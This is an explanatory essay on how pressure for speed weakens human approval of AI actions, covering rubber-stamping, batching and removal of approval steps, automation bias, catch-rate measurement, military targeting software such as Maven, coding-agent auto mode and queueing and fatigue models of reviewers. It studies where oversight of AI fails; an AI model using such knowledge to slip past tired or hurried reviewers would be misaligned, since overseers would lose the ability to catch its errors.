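# How pressure for speed weakens human approval of AI decisions

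## What an approval step is and how it can fail

Many automated systems prepare an action, then wait for a person to approve it before carrying it out. For example, a programmer might use a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. Before running a command that would delete a folder, the agent shows the command to the programmer and waits for them to approve or refuse it. The programmer has already answered forty of these requests that day, and more are waiting, including requests to install a package, overwrite a file and query a database.

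An approval step is a point at which a system must wait for a person's consent before an action takes effect. The person who gives or refuses consent is the reviewer, whatever their job title. The reviewer may be a doctor confirming a drug order or a military officer clearing a target that software has picked out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the usual reason for having a reviewer. AI agents can take wrong actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, so someone has to judge the actions as they arise.

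### In the loop, on the loop, and tempo

A system with a human in the loop cannot act without a person's approval, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when the person is slow or distracted, because a reviewer in the loop who does nothing holds up the work, while a supervisor on the loop who does nothing lets the action go ahead. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are really about which of these two arrangements people have in mind. Many systems mix them, acting alone on most decisions and passing the rest to a person, which is called escalation.

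The vocabulary is partly military. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the Pentagon's definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. An operator on the loop can monitor and halt an engagement, and a weapon with the human out of the loop selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. These definitions may already be out of date, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a revision of the underlying directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Mitchell and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers use "human in the loop" more loosely, for people who label data or give feedback. Only the narrow sense, in which the human can withhold consent, concerns approval.

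Tempo is the rate at which an organisation makes and carries out decisions. The U.S. Army's manual of operational terms defines it as the "relative speed and rhythm of military operations over time with respect to the enemy." Because tempo is relative, a headquarters that takes an hour over a decision is fast if its opponent takes two hours but slow if its opponent takes ten minutes, so no fixed speed is always fast enough. An insurer or a software company faces similar pressure from its competitors.

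### Rubber-stamping, batching and removal

Suppose a proper check takes six minutes and the system produces sixty requests an hour. One reviewer can check ten of them. The organisation could keep up by hiring five more reviewers or slowing the system down. If it does neither, fifty requests an hour will go without a proper check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this saturation of oversight. Requests can go without a proper check in three ways.

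Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), relying on earlier reporting, gives the example of officers who approved a targeting system's output in as little as twenty seconds. Rubber-stamping is hard to detect because it leaves the same complete record of request, name, time and approval as a careful review of a good system. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that don't rise when requests become more complicated. Another warning sign is a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes go up. These signs are only hints, since reviewers also get faster with practice.

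Batching means approving many decisions with one act of consent. A developer using the coding agent Claude Code can write a single standing rule that lets it run any Python command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that this comes close in practice to letting it run anything. The Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" also leaves room for batching, even in a system that officially has a human in the loop. Batching can usually be detected from logs if they record how many decisions each consent covered. It isn't always a failure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend one kind, in which the agent finishes a coherent piece of work and the reviewer then examines all the changes together, which can be easier to judge than thirty fragments. The value of a batched approval depends on the reviewer reading the contents and being able to refuse a single item.

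Removal means that the approval step goes away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switch to a mode that allows every action without asking, because otherwise they would have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A session with the prompts switched off has no approvals to count, so the evidence of removal is in settings files and written procedures.

### Too much trust and too little attention

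Lack of time only partly explains why reviewers approve AI decisions without reading them. Reviewers with time to spare also skip the check, and research on why they skip it has two main strands.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, separates two errors that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's directive without verifying it, or even when other sources contradict it. For example, a claims reviewer might sign a recommended denial although the medical file contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice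 a problem because the machine did not detect it. If a bank's software marks suspicious transfers, for example, the reviewer may approve a fraudulent transfer because it has no mark.

Pressure for speed weakens an approval step by dividing the reviewer's attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people become complacent, watching an automated task less closely, when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. An organisation therefore can't assume that experienced reviewers will stay attentive when new ones don't.

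Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. It comes from false alarms, which are warnings or requests for review where nothing was wrong. A nurse whose monitors have sounded all night because of loose sensors will be slower to reach the bed where something is wrong. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of warnings that users dismiss in order to proceed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem in software, using the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

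An approval prompt is both a machine's proposal and a warning that someone should check it. Reviewers may approve it without reading it because they trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias, or because they have learned to ignore its warnings, which is called alarm fatigue.

A remedy for one failure can worsen another. Adding warnings might catch some of what the software used to miss, which would reduce errors of omission, but it also creates more false alarms. Reviewers are less fatigued when there are fewer warnings, but they may come to assume that anything without a warning is safe.

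### Approval rate and catch rate

The approval rate is the share of requests that the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong requests that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate alone gives very little information about the catch rate, though it is easy to measure and people often quote it as evidence of rubber-stamping.

A reviewer who receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, might approve 970 and refuse 30. Those 30 refusals may include all of the dangerous requests or none of them.

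| What the reviewer refuses | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous request, and 20 harmless ones | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 100% |
| 30 requests picked at random | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97% | 3% on average |
| Only harmless requests | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% | 0% |

A perfect reviewer, who refused only the 10 dangerous requests, would approve 99%. Judged by approval rate alone, that reviewer looks more like a rubber stamp than the one in the bottom row, who caught nothing. The 97% figure is realistic, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve that share of permission prompts.

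The approval rate limits the share of dangerous requests a reviewer can catch. A reviewer who refuses 30 of 1,000 requests can stop at most 30 dangerous ones, so if 60 were dangerous, the catch rate could not exceed 50%. A reviewer who approves everything catches nothing. Ghanem relies on this when he writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. But the limit is useful only to someone who knows roughly how many requests were dangerous, and that number is usually unknown.

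One way to find out more is to plant known dangerous requests and count how many the reviewer refuses. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. This method measures the catch rate directly, provided that the planted cases resemble real ones and there are enough of them. With only ten, a reviewer who catches a quarter of dangerous requests will still miss all of them about one time in eighteen.

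The other way is to wait for outcomes, such as an accident or a successful appeal. Outcomes show what the reviewer missed but seldom what the reviewer caught, because nobody learns what a refused action would have done. If 4 of the 970 approved requests later cause harm, the reviewer missed at least 4. The catch rate stays unknown until somebody works out which of the 30 refusals were right.

### What a meaningful approval requires

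The catch rate measures how well a reviewer did but not whether the reviewer had a fair chance, and several authors have tried to list what a fair chance requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change the outcome. It calls approval "largely formal" where these are missing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes a more philosophical list from Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The lists overlap a good deal, and for an approval step they amount to five conditions: time, information independent of the system, competence, authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

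Pressure for speed first reduces the time a reviewer has. Ghanem proposes comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision. He argues that when a competent person needs longer than the situation allows, approving each action is not possible, and the honest choice is between a human on the loop and not automating the task. Timing also matters, because a reviewer who arrives after the consequential change has no control over it, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes.

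Independent information is anything the approver can check the proposal against besides the system's own account of it. Approval prompts often don't provide it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but the prompt does not show the code inside the script.

Ghanem expresses the value of independence as a formula. In a given case, the system has a chance b of making an error, and the reviewer has a chance t of missing an error if there is one. The share of cases that end in an uncaught error is the product of the averages of b and t, plus their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together.

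Suppose that, averaged over all cases, the machine has a 10% chance of making a bad decision and the reviewer has a 20% chance of letting a bad decision through. If the two chances are unrelated, 2% of cases end badly. Now suppose half the cases are hard, and on those the machine's chance is 20% and the reviewer's is 40%, while neither ever fails on the easy half. The averages are the same, but 4% of cases end badly. A reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is more likely to fail on the same cases as the machine, because the reviewer starts from the machine's mistakes.

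Competence, in Ghanem's scheme, means the reviewer could do the task unaided. That ability fades with disuse. Mitchell and colleagues trace this point to Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation": as a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare case that needs a person.

Authority means that a refusal stops the action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the European Union's AI Act as requiring a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present.

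The condition that reviewers can refuse without penalty is the easiest to overlook, because procedure manuals don't mention the penalties. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the overseer's willingness to intervene among the factors that determine whether oversight works, along with the effort intervening takes and the economic and reputational harm it can cause, including through delay. Approving often takes one click, while refusing may take a written reason and a conversation with an impatient manager. Where the organisation measures reviewers by output, every refusal also counts against them. Mitchell and colleagues would drop such targets and keep the review away from anyone who benefits from approval. That separation is difficult with a coding agent, because the reviewer is normally the person who wants the work finished.

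### What each kind of evidence can measure

Military doctrine and product advertising show how much speed the buyer wanted and whether anyone treated the approval step as an obstacle, but not what reviewers then did. Formal models predict how much checking a person with limited time would do, and their predictions are only as reliable as their assumptions about that person.

Experiments can measure the catch rate because the experimenter knows which recommendations are wrong, but their settings are artificial. The participants in Skitka's first study were 80 undergraduates earning course credit, and no real aircraft depended on them. Usage logs cover huge amounts of real work and show approval rates and review times, but they can't be used to measure the catch rate unless somebody has planted known errors or gone back to grade the requests.

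Hospital and industrial records count alarms and responses, and accident investigations add a few cases where the outcome is certain. Records from insurers and public agencies can show how many decisions one official signed in a day and how many were overturned on appeal, though the second figure covers only people who appealed. Wartime reports rely mostly on testimony. They can establish that a procedure existed and roughly how long it took, but they rarely include a count of all the decisions made. Trials of remedies come closest to showing cause because they compare reviewers with and without a design change. The most important result in these trials is whether reviewers caught a larger share of errors or only spent more time.

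## Speed as a stated goal in military doctrine and product claims

Armed forces argued for fast decisions long before they had AI. Their best-known argument comes from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In briefings from the 1970s onwards, he described combat as a contest in which each side repeatedly observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. Soldiers call this cycle the OODA loop, after the initials of the four steps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the hope behind military AI as making Boyd's cycle both faster and better.

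### Why acting faster is supposed to win

Suppose one headquarters completes the cycle in four hours and its opponent needs ten. By the time the slower side acts on what it saw, the faster side has acted twice, and the situation the slower side planned for no longer exists. Its next plan starts from a worse position and is also out of date before it is ready. Boyd expected this to leave the opponent too confused to respond coherently, even if most of its forces were still intact.

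The Marine Corps built much of its doctrine on speed. Its basic manual, *Warfighting*, defines tempo as "the consistent ability to operate quickly" and treats speed as a weapon. Because commanders cannot eliminate uncertainty, the manual recommends choosing a promising course of action with acceptable risk, and doing so before the enemy does. The Army also defines tempo relative to the enemy, and under the 2019 edition of its manual *Operations*, Army forces are expected to maintain a higher tempo than the enemy.

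If both sides halve their decision cycle, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time for checking. Approval takes up part of the cycle, so there is always a reason to shorten the approval step, and that reason gets stronger whenever the opponent shortens its cycle.

Doctrine also gives reasons to slow down, but most concern endurance. The Army's manual warns that a high tempo uses up people and supplies, so commanders should vary it. *Warfighting* describes the resulting pattern as "fast, slow, fast again." Another Marine manual, *Command and Control*, says a slower comparison of options may suit planning before a war.

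Boyd himself offers a better argument for care, because he gave the most weight to orientation. A side that has misread the situation gains nothing by acting sooner. AI software does much of the observing and orienting before a reviewer sees anything, so a reviewer who only has time to decide is relying on the software for the step Boyd thought mattered most.

### The memoranda of January and June 2026

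On January 9, 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth made speed a formal measure of success in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, though Hegseth doesn't define it. He called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables" and ordered monthly reports on deployment speed and operational cycle time for seven flagship projects. One of the seven develops AI agents for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

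Most of the strategy is about how fast the department buys and installs AI, not how fast an officer approves a strike. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Fast installation still affects approval. A less-tested model probably has more undiscovered faults, so the reviewer has more to catch. Frequent updates also mean that a reviewer who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to start again with its replacement.

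The cycle-time reports affect the reviewer more directly, because an officer who refuses a recommendation and asks for a second look lengthens the cycle. Nothing in the unclassified strategy specifically credits a refusal that turns out to be right. Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", which might pick up some bad decisions, and the strategy's classified annex may go further.

President Trump followed on June 5 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption, and told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." He also asked for rigorous testing and said commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties.

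Trump's memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." This describes a human on the loop. Being able to correct the system after it acts would satisfy the definition, even if nobody approved the action beforehand.

*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops several layers of review before deployment. An approval step is a sequential gate, but in the article's reading, the memorandum assumes that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates."

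### What the rules ask of a reviewer

The main American rule on human judgement in weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is older than both memoranda. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but sets no number for what is appropriate. Its only time limit applies to the weapon, which must finish its engagement within the period the operator intended, or else stop or request further input. The directive sets no minimum time that the operator must spend reviewing.

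Under the directive's strictest checks, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. There is an exception for time pressure. A supervised weapon can skip the senior review if it defends a base or a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fires only at objects such as missiles. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover targeting software, although officers use the output to choose what to strike.

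RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a London defence institute, points out that several Western militaries use similarly flexible terms. There is a practical reason to do so, since no single minimum time would suit both an officer facing an incoming missile, who has seconds, and one planning a strike on a building, who may have days. The department could still set a different minimum for each kind of decision, but the directive sets no minimums.

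It is also unclear whether the 2023 text still applies. Trump's deadline for revising it passed on September 3, 2026. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what safeguards he planned if a revision limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The revision was still pending in July, when Tan (2026) argued for a more modest update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The department does not appear to have published a new version since.

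The most recent statements come from the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two countries had agreed to keep a person involved in launching any "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden was narrower and clearer. They agreed that humans would always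 make the final decision to use nuclear weapons (CNAS, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, 2026).

An officer who signed after twenty seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. A general who approved a thousand-strike operation with one signature would also satisfy it, because the condition applies to the operation, not to each strike. None of these public texts sets a minimum review time or defines an adequate review.

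### What Maven shortened

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for finding and striking targets quickly. Palantir, a data analytics company, is the lead contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map. The version that U.S. Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. Once the user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft or missiles. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch the result.

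The most famous claim for Maven concerns the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using the system did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The assessment that CSIS quotes compares exercises with wartime work. The figure is also a total staff count, so it doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target or how many of the 2,000 judged targets.

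In March 2026, during the Iran campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded U.S. forces in the Middle East, wrote that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds." He did not say which processes.

Drew Cukor, the founding director of the project that produced Maven, said that before the new software, his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The table below applies that rough split to 100 hours of work and keeps analysis at 3 hours while reducing the time spent gathering data.

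| Hours gathering data | Hours analysing | Total hours | Speed-up | Analysis as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 3 | 100 | None | 3% |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 times | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 25 times | 75% |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 33 times | 100% |

A tenfold gain is therefore possible without anyone thinking less about any target. CSIS, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that an anonymous official credits image recognition with a tenfold gain and large language models with a further fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. Faster gathering alone could provide at most a 33-fold gain, so some of the total would have to come from faster analysis or from analysts working in parallel.

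Cooper's claim raises the same doubt. By Cukor's percentages, a ten-hour process included 18 minutes of analysis, which can't be done in seconds. Either Cooper meant only the clerical steps, or the software now does some of the analysis too. But Cukor estimated those percentages offhand in an interview, so this arithmetic isn't enough to tell which is true.

Descriptions of the system suggest that it shortened both. Much of the saving seems to be clerical. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. But the AI-enabled targeting tasks that RUSI lists also include some that require considerable judgement, such as proposing and prioritising courses of action and estimating collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without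 sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either.

Saving time on clerical work also adds pressure to shorten the human work that remains. In the third row of the table, analysis takes three of the remaining four hours. A commander who wants to halve the total again can save at most one hour by gathering information faster, so at least one more hour must come from analysis.

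Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people, and how much time, a judgement call needs. Their own proposal shows how pressure to shorten human review could arise. They want AI to help with the air tasking cycle, a 72-hour process in which planners assign aircraft to targets. Writing the orders would become a "push-button operation", and that stage would last only as long as people took to review and approve the result. Any further time savings at that stage would have to come from the review.

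### Coding agents and fewer interruptions

Companies that sell coding agents also describe human review as an obstacle to speed. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on the website for Anthropic's Claude products, Vorwerck (2026) grants that reviewing every command keeps a human in the loop. But she writes that when sessions last for hours or several run at once, "that oversight becomes the bottleneck." Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a program called a classifier checks each action in the user's place and blocks those that look harmful.

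The main productivity claim is that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, which means that eight out of nine interruptions are gone. By this measure, removing a prompt that would have led the user to catch a mistake is as much of a gain as removing one the user would have approved unread. However, Vorwerck adds that the classifier caught more dangerous actions in internal tests than developers did by hand.

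Her customers like not being interrupted. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," says Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who often has three or four sessions open at once. One of his agents ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. Any review he did in the morning came hours after the agent had run its commands. Vendors choose which customers to quote, so the post is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks buyers want than of how most developers work.

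### The case for speed

People also die because of slow decisions. A missile may hit a ship before anyone has approved the shot that would have stopped it. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles automatically once an operator activates that mode. Slowness is a problem in planned operations too. In the air tasking cycle, planners lock the target list 36 hours before the mission, and adding a target later can mean reworking the whole plan, so a missile launcher that scouts find the next day may survive to fire.

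A slow process is not necessarily a careful one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Both mistakes happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. If Cukor is even roughly right about how analysts spent their days, they had little time to check whether the building on the screen matched its description in the file. Software that assembles the file could give them that time.

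The argument for speed also applies to programming. At Gusto, a payroll software company, work across several code repositories used to stall while the AI agent waited for permission to open folders. When a developer spends an hour approving harmless requests, the company pays for that hour and the developer has less attention left for the code.

I find this case persuasive as far as it goes, but it depends on what the organisation does with the time it saves.

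Suppose an officer used to spend 97 minutes gathering data on a target and 3 minutes judging it, and software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes. In the same 100 minutes, the officer could now judge one target for 93 minutes, or handle ten targets with 3 minutes of judgement each. A commander who has to report cycle times has a reason to prefer handling ten targets. The claim about 20 people replacing 2,000 describes another choice, which is to use the saving to reduce staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves write that faster processes rarely bring much improvement unless the organisation also changes who decides, who validates and how people oversee the work.

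Strategies and advertisements show incentives, but people with the same incentive may behave differently. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for routine work because it is much faster than answering prompts. He turns it off and checks each action by hand when an agent can change the company's live infrastructure.

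## Models of a reviewer with limited time

An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds. A reviewer who takes no breaks and spends 30 seconds on each request can therefore review 960 requests. If twice as many arrive, the average review falls to 15 seconds.

Now suppose those 960 requests each need a six-minute check. The reviewer has time for only 80, so they can either glance at each request for 30 seconds or check 80 properly and approve the other 880 unread. If a proper check catches 90% of dangerous requests, checking 80 at random will catch 7.5% of the dangerous ones. Glancing at every request is better only if it catches more than 7.5% of them.

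### Queues and deadlines

Delays begin well before the reviewer runs out of time, because requests come in bunches. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, one reviewer handles requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average time from arrival to decision is the average review time divided by (1 minus utilisation), where utilisation is the share of the shift the reviewer is busy. If reviews average one minute, the average time to a decision is 5 minutes at 80% utilisation, 20 minutes at 95% and 100 minutes at 99%. If requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the queue grows without limit.

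Cutting a reviewer's idle time from 12 minutes an hour (80% utilisation) to 3 minutes (95%) makes the average delay four times as long, though a manager may see those 12 minutes as room for more work. The exact increase depends on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly one minute, the average delay would still rise from 3 minutes to 10.5.

Suppose the organisation insists on an average of 5 minutes from arrival to decision and doesn't hire anyone. Rearranging the formula gives the longest average review time that lets one reviewer meet this target.

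| Requests per hour | Longest average review | Share of the shift the reviewer is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 60 seconds | 80% |
| 96 | 33 seconds | 89% |
| 144 | 23 seconds | 92% |
| 192 | 18 seconds | 94% |

Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load, which would keep reviews from getting shorter in this way. Logs can show that reviews are getting shorter even if they don't include review times. If requests double while staff numbers stay the same and the queue is no older than before, reviewers must be spending less time on each request.

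### Speed and accuracy

Shorter reviews do harm only if reviewers decide less well in less time. Psychologists have studied how speed affects accuracy for more than a century. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first evidence on choices to a 1911 experiment in which Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer. Henmon grouped the answers by how long they took and found an orderly relation between decision time and accuracy.

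The leading explanation is that people collect noisy clues one after another and stop when the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. Under time pressure they lower the threshold, so they decide sooner, but a few misleading clues at the start are more likely to determine their answer.

Suppose each clue points to the right answer 60% of the time, and a person stops when one answer is ahead by a set number of clues.

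| Lead required before stopping | Average number of clues used | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 69% |
| 4 | 13.4 | 84% |
| 6 | 25.2 | 92% |

Cutting the number of clues from 25 to 13 lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while cutting it from 13 to 4 saves less time and lowers accuracy by about 14 more. An organisation that keeps cutting review time may therefore see little loss of accuracy at first and conclude that further cuts are safe.

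Approval is harder than comparing lines because nearly all requests are harmless. If 1 in 100 is dangerous and the clues are as reliable as before, a request still has only about a 5% chance of being dangerous after four clues in a row point to danger. A reviewer who has time for only four clues and picks the likelier answer will therefore rubber-stamp every request, despite reading something each time. A reviewer who also considers how bad the harm could be might refuse at 5%, but only if refusing has little downside.

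Some reviewers may instead save time by reading a few requests carefully and approving the rest immediately. Psychologists have proposed a similar account of the laboratory results, in which people mix instant guesses with careful decisions and speed up by guessing more often. Heitz reports that guessing can't be the whole explanation, because when the task was difficult, accuracy still varied with time after likely guesses were excluded. An average review time of 15 seconds could mean that reviewers hurry through every request, or that half the requests get 30 seconds and the rest almost none. Telling these apart requires knowing how long each review took.

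Heitz also describes experiments in which people set their thresholds close to the level that earned the most reward per unit of time, and adjusted them when that level changed. If an employer rewards the number of decisions, a lower threshold is a sensible response. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* points out that every decision process strikes some balance between speed and accuracy, whether or not anyone chose it, so an employer who never sets a review time still faces the trade-off.

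Most of this research uses simple judgements, often with deadlines of less than a second. The curve may be different for reading a medical file or a block of code. Reid and colleagues propose a test that would help find it. An organisation takes past cases, establishes the right answers with ample time and resources, and then counts how many errors its reviewers catch under their normal load. Repeating the test with different time limits would show how much accuracy reviewers lose with each cut in review time.

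### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

In the models so far, the reviewer works as well at the end of a shift as at the start. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity* to ask how many of a coding agent's actions a person should review.

In Turan's model, a program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

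r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C)),

where load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further request. The catch rate is 80% at the 35th request and 50% at the 50th. From the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalated it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Turan tried a range of thresholds on a set of 125 actions, with these results:

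| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in all three rows because harmless requests use up the reviewer's best attention. But escalating less helps only if the guard has some skill at picking out dangerous actions. In an example with 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25, Turan's formula gives an average of 5.6 dangerous actions caught if the reviewer sees all 100. If the guard sends only 50 but includes nine of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 7.8. If the guard picks its 50 at random, only five dangerous actions reach the reviewer, who catches about 4.4. Escalating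 everything would then be best, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

Turan acknowledges the model's main weakness, that he assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from real reviewers. The result that more review can be less safe follows directly from that assumption. The model also counts requests and ignores how long the reviewer spends on each, so a six-minute review is as tiring as a six-second one. The reviewer in the model starts out perfect, whereas people in Anthropic's test of Claude Code missed most dangerous commands even early in a session and did worse later.

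The 125 actions also differ from ordinary work. Turan deliberately included many hard cases, so 83 of them count as dangerous, a far higher share than usual. He labelled the actions himself, and any errors in his labels affect the table. To see how far judgements differ, he compared three AI personas rather than human reviewers. The "pragmatic" persona rated 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

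Real fatigue may follow a different pattern. Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated experts improve as they warm up before they decline. One example curve starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues based the shape on earlier psychological research, but they did not fit it to reviewers either.

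*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free images correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to about 72% in the late morning. This is a large decline, but it doesn't support Turan's curve, because the radiologists were flagging more healthy patients, whereas Turan's tired reviewer refuses too little. Mou and colleagues also suggest that a radiologist's performance could recover after lunch, while Turan's reviewer never recovers.

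An organisation could test the model by planting known dangerous requests at random points in real queues, varying how many requests each reviewer receives, and recording the share of planted requests caught at each point. If that share hardly changes with the number of earlier requests, fatigue is not a good reason to escalate fewer requests.

### When removing the step looks rational

A low catch rate also changes whether the approval step seems worth its cost. On average, reviewing a request prevents a loss equal to

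(chance of harm) × (loss if harm occurs) × (catch rate).

The step is worth keeping if this is more than the cost of the delay.

Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause a loss of $10,000, and each approval costs $2 in delay. Without review, the expected loss is $10 per request. A reviewer who catches half the harmful requests saves $5 per request, which is more than the delay costs, so the approval step should stay. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the figure from Anthropic's test, the reviewer saves $1.36, and removing the step would save 64 cents per request. The break-even catch rate is 20%. The dollar amounts are invented, so the example doesn't show whether any real company should remove its approvals.

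In the example, the requests are as dangerous as before, and only the reviewing has got worse. Pressure for speed can therefore lower the catch rate, which managers can then cite as proof that human review is a waste of time and should be removed.

That argument compares removing the step only with keeping it in its eroded state. If the organisation could raise the catch rate back to 50%, the step would be worth $3 per request after the cost of delay. Repairing the step would then be better than removing it, as long as the repair cost less than $3 per request.

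The delay cost may also fall, because a reviewer who clicks without reading is quicker. If it fell to 50 cents, even a 13.6% catch rate would justify the step. The $2 figure is more plausible when most of the delay comes from an agent waiting for its user to return to the keyboard.

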